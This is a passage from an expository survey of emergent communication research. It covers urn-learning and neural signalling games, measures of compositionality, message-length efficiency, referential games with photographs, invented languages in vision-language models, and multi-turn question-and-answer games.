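Freeborn accepts the objection to the earlier models and changes the receiver. His "minimalist" receiver has an urn for each part, so there is one each for red, blue, circle and square. After a success with "red circle", it adds a red-circle ball to both the red urn and the circle urn. Suppose that each urn has reached 200 balls. The red urn holds 100 for the red circle and 100 for the red square, and the circle urn holds 100 for the red circle and 100 for the blue circle. On getting "red circle", the receiver pools them:

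red circle 200, red square 100, blue circle 100, blue square 0

If it chose in proportion to these numbers, it would be right only half the time, however long it practised. Freeborn therefore sharpens the choice. The receiver picks each act with a probability proportional to exp(x/T), where x is the number of balls for that act and T sets how sharp the choice is. With T = 20, the red circle gets

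e¹⁰ ÷ (e¹⁰ + e⁵ + e⁵ + e⁰) ≈ 98.7%

With "rouge circle", only the circle urn is informative, so the receiver chooses almost evenly between the two circles. In Freeborn's simulation, which made the replacement after 50,000 rounds, this receiver lost almost exactly the expected half a bit.

The "generalist" receiver keeps counts for single parts, for whole messages, and for each of these together with the acts that earned rewards. It chooses acts by the whole message, as Barrett's receiver does, and reaches a signalling system just as often. How much information it loses when a new word arrives depends on a further assumption. If every combination containing "rouge" starts with one ball for each act, the receiver loses a full bit, as before. If it assumes that the new word is statistically independent of what it already knows, it keeps the meaning of "circle" and loses only half a bit. Freeborn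 regards this choice as useful flexibility, but it also means that the generalist passes LaCroix's test only because of how the modeller tells it to treat new words. Its old counts also make it learn the new word more slowly than the receiver that forgets.

Freeborn answers three objections. The first is that the sharpened rule is artificial, and he replies that choosing in proportion to past rewards is also a rule that somebody had to pick. The second is that the receivers have the solution built in, and he replies that they are more general learners and could also learn "either, but not both". That is true of the generalist but not of the minimalist, which adds up separate scores for the two parts. To learn "either, but not both", the minimalist would need one act to outscore the other when exactly one part is present and lose when both or neither are. But with additive scores, that act's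 leads for "first only" and "second only" sum to the same total as its leads for "both" and "neither", so one total cannot be positive and the other negative. The third objection is that the final act still depends on the whole message. Freeborn accepts this, but says that what matters is how the receiver arrives at the act.

His receivers meet LaCroix's objection, since they keep what they know about one part when they lose the other. But they cannot understand a new combination of familiar words, which is the ability compositional language is best known for. Say the players have met only the red circle, the red square and the blue circle. When the minimalist first gets "blue square", it finds balls for the blue circle in the blue urn and balls for the red square in the square urn. Neither urn favours the blue square, because that act has never earned a reward. Acts in this model have no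 parts, so the receiver cannot assemble one from a colour and a form. That would require states and acts that have parts.

### Parts that stand alone and parts that modify

A receiver can also learn what part of a message means if that part sometimes arrives alone. Barrett, Skyrms and Cochran (2018), in *Hierarchical Models for the Evolution of Compositional Language*, add two "executive" agents to the game with two senders. One decides which of the senders may speak, and the other tells the receiver how to interpret what arrives. If a task calls only for the colour, one word is enough. In their first game each sender has a fixed feature to report, and in the second the senders develop these roles as they learn. A further version, in Barrett, Cochran and Skyrms (2020), *On the Evolution of Compositional Language*, reduces the payoff for each signal sent, which gives senders a reason not to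 say more than a task needs. The receiver learns each word when it arrives alone and combines the meanings when both arrive. LaCroix accepts that this produces compositional signalling but attributes it to the executives' control over the basic game, not to the syntax of the messages.

In all these games the meanings of a message's parts just add up. Franke regards this as a trivial kind of composition, because "red" and "circle" each make a claim of their own. Words such as "not" and "smallest" work differently. Shane Steinert-Threlkeld's negation game (2016), which Todd and colleagues describe, pairs each state with its opposite, such as danger with safety. For 2n states there are n ordinary symbols and one symbol for "not". After 10,000 rounds, urn learners succeeded between 61% and 85% of the time in games with four to sixteen states. They did not have to discover how negation works,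 because the rules required a receiver who got "not" and another symbol to find the act for that symbol and do the opposite. In another version, the agents chose what the special symbol meant from a short list.

Order does not matter in the variant that Todd and colleagues built, because the rules already give the two symbols in a message different functions. The agents have to agree on which symbol means "not". The receiver looks for its own "not" symbol in either position and negates the other symbol. If neither symbol is its "not", it picks one of the two at random and acts on that alone.

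Steinert-Threlkeld later used neural networks in a game where objects differed in properties such as size. Some symbols came to indicate which property mattered, and others whether the target had the most or the least of it. The receiver can't identify an object from "least" without knowing which property it applies to, so the second symbol modifies the first.

### Do neural networks need compositional codes?

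Neural agents can treat states as bundles of features, so they can be tested on new combinations. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, gave a sender inputs with two to four attributes, each with between 4 and 100 possible values. The sender wrote a string of fixed length, and the receiver had to reconstruct every attribute from it. The agents trained on 90% of the possible inputs and were tested on the other 10%, which combined familiar values in new ways.

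The researchers wanted to know which kind of structure a code had, since topographic similarity does not distinguish ordered codes from order-free ones. For each position in the string, they found the attribute about which its symbol carried the most mutual information and the attribute about which it carried the second most. Positional disentanglement averages the gap between them over the positions:

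[I(symbol; best attribute) − I(symbol; second-best attribute)] ÷ H(symbol)

Here H is the symbol's entropy, the number of bits needed on average to say which symbol it is. A score of 1 means that each position reports on one attribute only. Bag-of-symbols disentanglement uses the same formula, with the number of times each symbol occurs in place of the symbol at a position. Three codes for the four shapes show the difference:

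| Code | Red circle | Red square | Blue circle | Blue square | Positional | Bag-of-symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour first, form second | AA | AB | BA | BB | 1 | 0 |
| The same with the squares' names swapped | AA | BB | BA | AB | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Own symbol for each value, in any order | AC | DA | CB | BD | 0 | 1 |

The code in the middle row is one of the crosswise codes from Barrett's game. Its second letter still marks form, but its first letter alone gives no information about colour or form.

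Networks generalised well when the number of possible inputs was large. With two attributes of ten values each, they got none of the new combinations right, and with a hundred values each they were nearly perfect. More training examples don't fully explain this. When Chaabouni and colleagues kept the sample at 10,000 inputs but raised the number of values per attribute from 100 to 140 and then 200, accuracy on new combinations fell from 92.7% to 66.7% and then 22.8%. The networks did best when they had seen each value combined with many others.

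The compositionality of the code made little difference to accuracy on new inputs. Only 4 of 141 settings showed a significant correlation between that accuracy and any of the three measures of compositionality, which is about what chance would produce at the 1% threshold used. Most settings had at most ten runs, so only a very strong correlation could have reached significance. But the pattern also held in a setting with many successful runs, where codes with over 98% accuracy had positional scores anywhere from 0.02 to 0.72. *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (Kharitonov and Baroni, 2020) reached a similar conclusion with hand-designed codes.

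Of the codes with a positional score above 0.5, 90% reached more than 80% accuracy on new inputs, compared with 50% of codes with a bag-of-symbols score that high and 11% of codes with topographic similarity that high. These percentages pool all the settings, including small ones where hardly any code generalised, so the differences may partly reflect where each kind of high score tended to occur. Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that ordered composition is sufficient for generalisation but not necessary. They also found that new receivers learned the more compositional codes faster.

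Symbol order mattered even in codes with no visible positional structure. One code with a positional score of only 0.05 generalised almost perfectly, but when the researchers rearranged the symbols within each message, the receiver almost never recovered both attributes. The same happened with a code that scored 0.70. Its messages had three positions for two attributes of a hundred values each. The third position alone let the receiver identify the first attribute 89% of the time, and the second position alone let it identify the other attribute 68% of the time. The first position was almost useless by itself, but it resolved ambiguities in the other two, which used only 98 and 96 different symbols for a hundred values. Adding it to either of them raised accuracy on the corresponding attribute to 100%.

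That example suggests that the meaningful units of a learned code need not be single symbols. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2025) presents an algorithm for finding these units. Given messages paired with their meanings, it computes the mutual information between every run of consecutive symbols and every set of features. It records the pair with the highest value, deletes that pair wherever it occurs, and repeats the process on what remains. On artificial languages whose units were known, it recovered the units' forms and meanings much better than methods borrowed from machine translation.

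The algorithm found many units several symbols long in codes that neural agents had invented. In one game with four attributes of four values each, a code needs only sixteen units, one for each value, but the algorithm found 223, with an average length of about three symbols. Most units stood for one or two values. Synonyms were more common than ambiguous units in all five codes that Boldt and Mortensen examined. They would expect this, because training penalises ambiguous messages but not synonymous ones. The size of the units' meanings showed no clear relation to topographic similarity, though five codes are too few to be sure.

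The algorithm does not record where in a message a unit occurs, which puts ordered codes at a disadvantage. In the code AA, AB, BA, BB, the letter A means red in first place and circle in second. The mutual information between "contains A" and "is red" is 0.31 bits, compared with 0.81 bits between the whole message AA and "is a red circle". The algorithm would therefore rank whole messages above their parts, although the code is perfectly ordered. Boldt and Mortensen mention that the search could include positions, but did not try it.

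### Why networks give common things long names

In human languages, common words tend to be short, a pattern documented by the linguist George Zipf and now called Zipf's law of abbreviation. Giving short names to common things saves the most effort. *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019) tested whether neural agents would do the same. The r-th most common of a thousand inputs had a probability proportional to 1/r, so the most common came up 13% of the time and the rarest a thousand times less often. The sender could write up to 30 symbols, one of which ended the message.

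With an alphabet of 40 symbols including the end mark, the best code is easy to work out. The commonest input gets the end mark alone, the next 39 inputs get one symbol and the end mark, and the remaining 960 get two symbols and the end mark. The average length is then

0.13 × 1 + 0.44 × 2 + 0.43 × 3 ≈ 2.3

The networks' messages averaged 29.4 symbols, and the most common inputs got the longest messages. Identifying an input takes about 7.5 bits on average, but 29 symbols could carry more than 150 bits.

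Chaabouni and colleagues traced this to the receiver. Untrained senders produced symbols roughly at random and did not favor long messages. But an untrained receiver's internal states were further apart for the long messages of trained senders than for shorter codes. Long messages are therefore easier to tell apart from the start, and the sender faces no penalty for writing them. When they added a penalty for each symbol to the training loss, common inputs got shorter messages, but fewer runs succeeded. Too high a penalty prevented communication.

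Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020), in *LazImpa*, changed both agents. Their "impatient" receiver guesses the input after every symbol, and its loss is the average over all these guesses. Suppose there are eight equally likely inputs and a message has four symbols. If only the last symbol is informative, the first three guesses each have a loss of 3 bits and the last has none, so the average is 2.25 bits. If the first symbol identifies the input, the average is zero. Training with this loss therefore moves information to the front of the message, so early and late positions play different roles.

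Impatience does not shorten messages, though. If the loss is 3 bits after the first symbol and 0 after the second, a two-symbol message has an average loss of (3 + 0) ÷ 2 = 1.5 bits, but two more symbols of padding lower the average to 0.75. So the sender also has to be "lazy", with a penalty on length. This penalty stays low while the agents are still learning to communicate and rises once they succeed, because an early penalty led them to poor codes. The table compares average lengths, weighted by how often each input occurs, for the same thousand inputs and alphabet of 40. The English and Arabic figures use the thousand most common words in each language.

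| Code | Average length |
|---|---|
| Best possible | 2.29 |
| Arabic | 3.14 |
| English | 3.68 |
| Impatient receiver, lazy sender | 3.78 |
| Fixed charge on length from the start | 7.22 |
| Random typing | 21.30 |
| Ordinary neural agents | 29.40 |

Rita and colleagues report that agents came close to the best possible message lengths only when both sender and receiver were modified. They also replaced symbols in the unmodified agents' long messages with random ones, one at a time, and found that only about 11% of the symbols affected the receiver's answer.

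Senders still filled the available space in the 2025 study *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, where every message ran to the maximum length after training even though senders were free to stop early. People can behave the same way. Chaabouni and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Jasmeen Kanwal and others, in which people using a miniature language preferred longer words when these took no extra effort, because longer words were easier to tell apart.

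## What do messages refer to when the stimuli are images or sounds?

The neural agents that Chaabouni and colleagues tested for compositional codes received their stimuli as lists of attributes. Agents that receive a photograph get only a grid of pixel values. A round of a visual referential game usually runs like this:

- An encoder, which is a neural network for images, turns each picture into a vector, a list of dozens to thousands of numbers. Write u₁, u₂ and so on for the vectors of the candidates.
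- The sender takes the target's vector and produces one symbol or a string of them.
- The receiver turns the message into a vector z, scores each candidate by the product z · u, and picks candidate i with probability exp(z · uᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(z · uⱼ).

Suppose the vector for a message is (1, 2), and the encoder gives (1, 1) for a picture of a red circle and (2, −1) for a picture of a blue square. The scores are 3 and 0, so the receiver picks the red circle with probability e³ ÷ (e³ + 1) ≈ 95%.

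The rules of the game affect what the messages can be about. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) sorts referential games by whether the receiver picks from candidates or rebuilds the stimulus, and by whether the sender sees all the candidates or only the target. If both players see the same picture, they can communicate about anything in it, even a bright pixel in one corner. If the sender sees one dog and the receiver another, they can only usefully communicate about what the two pictures have in common.

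The same set-up would work for recordings, given an encoder that accepts sound, and loudness or background hiss might then take the place of the bright pixel. But the evidence is about pictures. *ELCC* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024) collects 73 sets of messages from published systems. The stimuli in its signalling games are pictures or artificial lists of features, and sound appears only as a medium for messages.

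### Early experiments with photographs

In Luc Steels's Talking Heads experiment, two robots interacted freely and developed a language with little resemblance to a human one. *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning* (2016) describes this result and reports pilot experiments in which neural networks succeeded with codes that were similarly unlike human language. *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016) set the pattern for later work. It used 100 photographs of each of 463 kinds of thing, such as cats, apples and cars. In each round, both players saw photographs of two different things. The sender knew which was the target and sent one symbol out of 10 or 100, and the receiver, who saw the photographs in random order, guessed the target. The image encoder had already learned to recognise objects from labelled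 photographs.

After training, sender-receiver pairs succeeded at least 99% of the time. Senders with a generic network used only two symbols. Two are enough when the sender sees both pictures, since it can send A if the target is the brighter picture and B if it is the darker one. A receiver that makes the same comparison always picks the target, although neither symbol describes it. Senders whose network compared the pictures feature by feature used up to 58 symbols.

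To see whether the symbols matched human categories, Lazaridou and colleagues grouped the 463 things by the symbol the sender used most for each, then compared these groups with 20 categories such as mammals and weapons. They measured purity, the share of things that belong to the most common category in their group. Purity reached 46% for the best pair, compared with 19% for a random assignment of symbols.

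They also showed the sender and receiver different photographs of the same kind of thing, for example a Chihuahua to the sender and a Boston terrier to the receiver. Purity rose slightly, which they took as a sign of more general meanings. But the purity expected by chance rose too, and in three of the four settings that can be matched across the two versions, purity exceeded chance by less with different photographs than with the same ones.

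Two years later, *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues, 2018) compared agents that received attributes with agents that received raw pixels. With attributes and five candidates, agents that could write up to ten symbols succeeded 98.5% of the time on familiar things and 81.6% on new ones, and similar things tended to get similar messages. In the pixel experiments, which had four versions, the agents also had to learn to see, because their encoders started untrained and learned only from success in the game. Each picture showed one object in one of eight colours and five shapes, and the object's position and the floor's colour varied.

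| Version | Candidates | Players' views | Messages used | Success on new pictures | What the messages described |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | Same | 1,068 | 93.6% | Largely the object's position |
| B | 2 | Same | 13 | 93.4% | Nothing recognisable |
| C | 2 | Different | 8 | 85.7% | Mainly colour |
| D, with colours and shapes balanced | 2 | Different | 5 | 89.9% | Colour only |

The success rates are similar, but the codes have little in common. In version D, a sender who names only the colour always succeeds when the other object has a different colour, which happens about four times in five, and succeeds half the time otherwise. This gives 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90%, almost exactly what the agents achieved. They had found a complete colour code, and mentioning shape could have added only ten percentage points. Lazaridou and colleagues concluded that such codes overfit to the game and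 amount to naming conventions for one situation.

### Success without shared concepts

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, rebuilt the 2016 games and measured how similar each pair of photographs was in the encoder's output and in the vectors that the sender and the receiver computed from it. In successful pairs of agents trained on the same pictures, the sender's similarities correlated with the receiver's at 0.98, but either agent's correlated with the encoder's at only 0.33. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 for the encoder and −0.27 for the sender. A cabin in a field and a telephone had a similarity of 0.02 for the encoder and 0.94 for the sender. The agents had come to agree with each other by moving away from the encoder's similarities, which did reflect categories.

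They then gave the trained agents vectors of random numbers in place of photographs. The table shows success rates, where guessing would give 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on same pictures | Tested on different pictures | Tested on random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pictures | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different pictures | 98% | 83% | 87% |

In over 99% of the random pairs, the sender's most likely symbol changed when the other item became the target, as one would expect if the symbol expressed a comparison such as "the brighter one". A success rate of 100% therefore means that the receiver can identify the target within the pair, but the symbol may carry no information about the target outside that pair.

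The noise test is weaker evidence on its own, because a person who calls dogs "dog" might still manage "the darker one" for two grey patches. The distorted similarities strengthen the case, at least for agents trained with both players seeing the same pictures. For those trained with the players seeing different pictures, Bouchacourt and Baroni's conclusion that the agents captured no general concepts seems too strong. These agents succeeded 83% of the time when the two players' photographs differed, so they must have used something that photographs of one kind of thing tend to share. The sender also represented photographs within a broad class, such as mammals, as slightly more alike than the encoder did. But this version of the game was hard to learn, and only 19 of 100 runs succeeded.

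*Avoiding hashing and encouraging visual semantics in referential emergent language games* (2019) compares such codes to hashes, the short strings that computers calculate from files. A hash distinguishes a file from others without describing its contents.

Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, explained why the game allows this. They assumed that the sender sees only the target, that the distractors are independent random draws, and that the receiver can learn any rule. With two candidates, the average loss in bits is then

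Σ P(m)²

where P(m) is how often the sender uses message m. Which pictures share a message makes no difference. Take four grey patches with brightness 1, 2, 9 and 10, and two messages. A sender could group 1 with 2 and 9 with 10, or it could group 1 with 9 and 2 with 10. Each message has probability ½ either way, so the loss is ½ bit and the receiver succeeds 75% of the time under both codes.

The codes score differently if the receiver has to reproduce the brightness and is penalised by the squared error. Its best answer is the average brightness of the patches that share the message. The sensible grouping gives answers of 1.5 and 9.5 and an average squared error of 0.25. The crossed grouping gives 5 and 6 and an average squared error of 16. Ben Zion and colleagues proved that every optimal code in the rebuilding game groups similar stimuli together, provided that the sender can use at least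 one code that does so.

The proof concerns what the best codes can look like, and the codes that real networks learn are less arbitrary than it permits. In experiments with pictures of simple shapes, when agents were trained to find a target picture among candidates, pictures that shared a message varied 18% less than if they had been shuffled among the messages. When agents were trained to rebuild the picture instead, the reduction was 48%. But when the agents trained to rebuild pictures had to find the target among 41 candidates, they succeeded 32% of the time, compared with 62% for agents trained on that task.

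### Games that reward general meanings

One remedy is to make low-level details unreliable. Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, trained agents on 1.3 million photographs from 1,000 categories. The sender saw only the target and sent one of 2,048 symbols, and the receiver had to find the target among 128 candidates. In some runs, random cropping, recolouring and blurring during training gave the two players different versions of the target. The players' image encoders started untrained, and in some runs the players shared a single encoder.

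| Encoder | Altered views in training | New photographs | Unfamiliar categories | Pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | No | 91.2% | 90.8% | 43.4% |
| Shared | No | 92.8% | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Separate | Yes | 81.5% | 72.0% | 0.8% |
| Shared | Yes | 82.2% | 73.7% | 0.8% |

Guessing succeeds 0.8% of the time, so with altered views the agents could no longer communicate about noise. Altered views also lowered success on ordinary photographs by about ten points. Communicating about categories need not lower success that much. A sender who always named the right one of the 1,000 categories would let the receiver succeed about 94% of the time, but the agents had not found such a good code.

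Dessì and colleagues note that the agents' failure on noise does not prove that the symbols stand for anything a person would recognise, so they also compared the symbols with the categories of the photographs. The mutual information between the two, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.58 for agents with separate encoders and altered views, and 0.50 for agents with separate encoders and unaltered views. With a shared encoder and unaltered views, the match was no better than chance. Some symbols covered sensible groups that have no English word, such as birds on branches, dogs indoors, or things that glow in the dark.

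Different views worked well here, yet agents trained on entirely different photographs in 2018 still scored 87% on noise. Those agents had only two candidates, the sender saw both, and the encoder was fixed. Any of these differences could explain the gap, and no experiment has separated them. The kind of alteration also matters. In *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021), randomly rotating the sender's pictures tended to make the messages reflect the pictures' content more, while adding random noise mainly made the game harder.

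Harder distractors are another remedy, with mixed results. In the 2018 experiments with attributes, Lazaridou and colleagues drew the candidates from things that appear together in photo captions, so a goat came with sheep and cows more often than with bicycles. Learning took longer, and the things that shared a message became less alike, with a median similarity of 0.15 to 0.17, against 0.26 to 0.43 with random distractors. Because goats and sheep now needed separate messages, the agents could most safely reuse a message for things that seldom appear together. They drew finer distinctions, but their messages became less like the names of categories. Adding distractors seems to help more. In the pixel experiments, the code had some visible structure with 20 candidates but not with two.

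*Emergent Communication of Generalizations* (Mu and Goodman, 2021) changes the target from a single picture to a concept that several pictures share, such as "red triangle" or "blue or rectangular". In the set version, the sender and receiver see the same pictures, with ten targets and ten distractors in the experiments with shapes. In the concept version, they see different examples of the same concept. The paper compares both versions with a game that has one target picture. The last column gives the mutual information between messages and concepts, corrected for chance and scaled so that 1 is a perfect match.

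| Stimuli | Target | Success, familiar concepts | Success, new concepts | Match with concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | One picture | 97% | 98% | 0.04 |
| Shapes | Set | 92% | 87% | 0.59 |
| Shapes | Concept | 88% | 75% | 0.66 |
| Birds | One picture | 93% | 89% | 0.05 |
| Birds | Set | 89% | 78% | 0.17 |
| Birds | Concept | 88% | 73% | 0.26 |

The agents with the highest success sent messages that were almost unrelated to the concepts. This is not in itself a fault, because a sender with a single target picture can describe where the triangle is instead of what it is. A transfer test is more informative. Agents trained on single pictures of shapes scored 50% in the concept game, no better than guessing, while agents trained on sets scored 90%, although they had never played with separate pictures. With larger sets of targets, similar concepts also got more similar messages. With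 one target, giving the players separate pictures had this effect for birds but not for shapes.

The improved codes were still only partly compositional. Mu and Goodman trained a small network to combine the messages for two concepts into a message for both, then tested it on new combinations. Receivers succeeded 65% to 70% of the time with the network's messages, compared with 84% to 86% with the sender's own. One sender's message for "yellow triangle" combined parts of its messages for "yellow" and "triangle", but its message for "green triangle" used no part of its message for "triangle".

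### Agents that already know a language

The 2016 study also included an early attempt to give the symbols meanings that people would understand. Lazaridou and colleagues had the sender alternate between playing the game and learning the English names of objects, using the same symbols for both. They then showed people the sender's word and two pictures, most of which contained none of the objects the sender had learned to name. People picked the right picture 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. One sender used "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, and all ten people who saw it understood.

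Vision-language models, which learn from pictures and human text together, start with far more than a hundred names. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues, 2026) tested four such models from 2024 and 2025 without further training. Both players saw the same ten pictures, which were flags, everyday photographs or computer-drawn scenes of simple solids. The sender had to describe the target either in ordinary language or in a concise language it invented for the ten pictures. With about ten characters per description, GPT-4o identified 89% of flags in its invented language and 79% in ordinary language. The invented language also did better on photographs at every length tested, but not consistently on the drawn scenes.

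These figures count the characters in the description but not those in the dictionary that defines its words. For one set of flags, GPT-4o's dictionary defined "Twinstar" as two green stars on a striped background and "Sunface" as a sun with a face. A receiver with access to such a dictionary is reading English descriptions of the pictures. The words for flags are easy to guess even without a dictionary. Receivers who did not know that the sender was using an invented language lost only 10 to 15 points on flags, but they lost 30 to 40 on the drawn scenes, where GPT-4o's words included "snarp", "zorp" and "plok". This loss is a rough measure of how much of the meaning comes from the new convention rather than from English.

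Carmeli and colleagues also had fifteen people play as receivers without the dictionary. When the sender could use only one invented word, people found the right flag 43% of the time, where chance was 10%. The four models averaged 47%, and GPT-4o reached 71% when reading words invented by GPT-4o. Models with similar training could also partly follow each other's deliberately obscure codes without exchanging a dictionary. When limited to one word of ordinary language, GPT-4o made up a word, without being asked to, for 46% of the flags and 64% of the drawn scenes.

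In *Lexical Consensus*, Vera (2026) tested simple programs that compared pictures using a fixed, pretrained vision encoder and had no knowledge of language. The programs learned nonsense words from Lewis Carroll, such as "slithy" and "mimsy", as bare labels. The experimenter, not a sender, paired the words with pictures, so the results concern which meanings are easy to learn. Each test used three words with five example pictures each, so guessing would give 33% accuracy. The programs named new pictures correctly 94.3% of the time when each word stood for one category. When each word covered two categories, accuracy fell to 84.7% if the encoder placed the two close together, 65.4% at a middle distance and 53.0% if they were far apart.

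Vera then tested whether closeness in the encoder's representations or closeness in meaning was responsible, using 100 pairs of categories and a dictionary-based measure of meaning. Pairs that were close for the encoder gave about 88% and pairs that were far apart gave about 82%, whether or not they were related in meaning. The difference is small, but meaning had no detectable effect of its own. In a further experiment, learners that had seen different examples mostly agreed on the words before they exchanged any feedback, because they shared an encoder. Unlike the agents in the 2018 study, Vera's learners could hardly drift from the encoder's similarities, since most of them compared pictures directly using its representations.

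Pretraining therefore removes different parts of the problem that Lewis posed, depending on what the agents share. Two agents with the same encoder already tend to group the world in similar ways, but they still have to agree on a word for each group, and any nonsense word would do. Two agents with the same language already agree on the words too, apart from ones such as "zorp". Their success shows how far shared associations can replace a convention.

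Starting with English also doesn't guarantee that the words keep their English meanings if the agents go on training together, because the symmetry that Skyrms pointed out in Lewis's game still holds. Denamganaï proved that if both agents swap the meanings of words such as "red" and "blue", every score based on rebuilding the stimulus stays the same, but an outsider who reads the messages as English would get the colours wrong.

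## What do several rounds of exchange achieve that one message does not?

In the games with photographs, the receiver got one message about the target and then had to choose, whereas people who are unsure what a description means usually ask. Whether asking helps depends on what each player knows. When both players want the same outcome and only the sender has private information, a conversation can do no better than a single message of the same total capacity.

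If the receiver in the four-shapes example asks first about colour and then about form, the sender can predict both questions and send "red circle" straight away. The same holds for longer conversations. The receiver's questions depend only on what it has heard so far, so the sender can work out each one in advance and send all its answers in one message. The receiver then knows exactly what it would have known at the end of the conversation. If the sender speaks t times and chooses from k messages each time, there are at most k to the power t different series of answers, so it needs at most that many single messages to choose from. This is still true if the receiver chooses its questions partly by chance, because a random rule is an average of fixed ones.

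The argument assumes shared interests, because when interests conflict, extra rounds can change what a sender is willing to reveal. It also assumes that the sender can send a message that long, that nothing gets lost on the way, and that the receiver has nothing to contribute.

The receiver often has something to contribute, because only it knows what it needs to find out. Suppose each object has ten features with two possible values each, and the receiver needs the value of one feature. A sender who speaks once, without knowing which feature that is, must describe all ten, which takes 10 bits. If the receiver first names the feature, the question takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits and the answer 1 bit. With a thousand features, a full description takes 1,000 bits, while the question and answer together take about 11. In Skyrms's small game, where the receiver faces one of two problems, asking doesn't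 reduce the total, because the question and answer take one bit each and a full description takes two. The receiver has to ask there because the sender has only two messages, too few for a full description.

### A questioner with a task

In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) built a game of this kind, Task and Talk, for two neural networks. Its 64 objects cover every combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles, such as dotted or filled. One network, the answerer, sees an object. The other, the questioner, must find out two of the object's three attributes, and the answerer does not know which two. The questioner speaks first, each player says one word per turn, and after two rounds the questioner names two values. The words have no meaning at the start. Each player earns 1 point if both values are right and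 loses 10 otherwise. The questioner sees no set of objects, but Denamganaï and Walker point out that the game could still count as referential, with all the possible attribute values as candidates.

Kottur and colleagues trained the networks on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest, under three different limits on what the players could say and remember.

| Question words | Answer words | Answerer remembers earlier turns | Familiar objects, both values right | New objects, both values right | New objects, at least one right |
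|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% | 94.9% |

Pure guessing would get both values right 6.3% of the time and at least one right 43.8% of the time. The figures for both values on new objects match 20, 30 and 58 correct answers out of 78. Thirteen held-out objects with six tasks each would give that total (the order of the two attributes counts). Thirteen objects make a small test, but the gap between 30 and 58 is wide. The average of the last two columns is the share of single attributes that the questioner got right, which was 53%, 63% and 85%.

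The answerer had 64 words, enough to give every object its own, and over two turns it could use 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of words. It mostly ignored the questions and named the object. For example, two quite different pairs of words both stood for a filled red triangle. The questioner looked up the object and reported the attributes it needed, so the game had become Lewis's one-way game. A new object had no agreed name, and the two agents usually failed on it.

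Kottur and colleagues expected that twelve answer words, enough for one per attribute value, might produce a readable code, but the code that emerged was not readable. Two turns with twelve words still allow 144 pairs, more than the 64 objects need. The agents did start to use the questions. The questioner used its first word to tell the answerer which two attributes mattered, and its second word added nothing. The answerer then used its two words together to pick out one of the sixteen combinations of values, so neither word meant anything by itself. The agents again had no name for a pair of values that had not come up in training.

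Four answer words allow only sixteen pairs, and an answerer that ignored the questions could then succeed at most half the time. It could, for instance, always give the colour and the shape. The questioner would succeed whenever it needed those two, and otherwise would know one value and have to guess the other:

⅓ · 1 + ⅓ · ¼ + ⅓ · ¼ = ½

The answerer's reply therefore has to depend on the question. Kottur and colleagues also removed the answerer's memory, so that its answer depended only on the object and on the question it had just heard. They changed the vocabulary and the memory at the same time, so we cannot tell from their results which change helped, but one can work out why both matter. With a memory, the answerer could still learn the task from the first question and use its two words as a joint code for sixteen combinations, which it cannot do without one.

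Suppose the questioner always asks the same two questions for the same pair of attributes. Two answers from a four-word vocabulary can be combined in sixteen ways, exactly one for each combination of the two values the questioner needs, so neither answer can depend on the third attribute. Two pairs of attributes cannot share the same two questions, because sixteen combinations of answers cannot identify the values of all three attributes. Each of the three question words must therefore be used for two of the three pairs. If a word is used for colour with shape and for colour with style, the first use means its answer cannot depend on style and the second means it cannot depend on shape, so it depends on colour alone. Any perfect code of this sort has one question word for each attribute and, in reply to it, one answer word for each of that attribute's values.

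The trained agents found a code like this. The questioner used Y to ask about shape, X for colour and Z for style, and the answer "1" meant blue after X and triangle after Y. The questioner did not always ask in the order of its task, since it could rearrange the answers at the end. Most of its questions settled by about the twentieth epoch (stage) of training, when accuracy was climbing from 40% to 80%, and the last around the 170th. The pair still failed on about a quarter of the new tests, mostly because the answerer gave a wrong value for the right attribute, such as a wrong colour when asked about colour. A network can therefore learn a code with the right structure and still misapply it to an object it has never seen.

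### Who speaks first

The order of speaking matters in this game even though the players want the same thing. Keep the four answer words, but let the answerer open the conversation before it has heard a question. It names the colour, say. The questioner then reveals its task, and the answerer replies once more. If the questioner needs colour and shape, or colour and style, the second answer supplies the missing value. If it needs shape and style, the opening word was useless, and one four-way answer can give the shape but leaves the style to a guess:

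⅓ · 1 + ⅓ · 1 + ⅓ · ¼ = ¾

When the questioner speaks first, the same two answers are enough for a perfect score. When the answerer speaks first, a quarter of the successes are lost, because it uses its first word before it knows what the questioner needs. With 64 answer words the order would make no difference, because the answerer could name the object in its first word. So when messages are small, the player who knows which information matters should speak before the player who has it.

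### Conversations that end when the receiver is ready

Conversations in Task and Talk had a fixed length, but in *Emergent Communication in a Multi-Modal, Multi-Step Referential Game* (Evtimova, Drozdov and colleagues, 2018) the receiver decided when to stop. The sender saw a photograph of a mammal, and the receiver had a written description of each mammal in the game, about nine words long once common words were left out. The sender opened with a 32-bit message. The receiver could then name a mammal, or reply with 32 bits of its own and wait for another message, for at most ten exchanges. The receiver kept a memory of the conversation, while the sender based each message only on the photograph and the receiver's latest reply.

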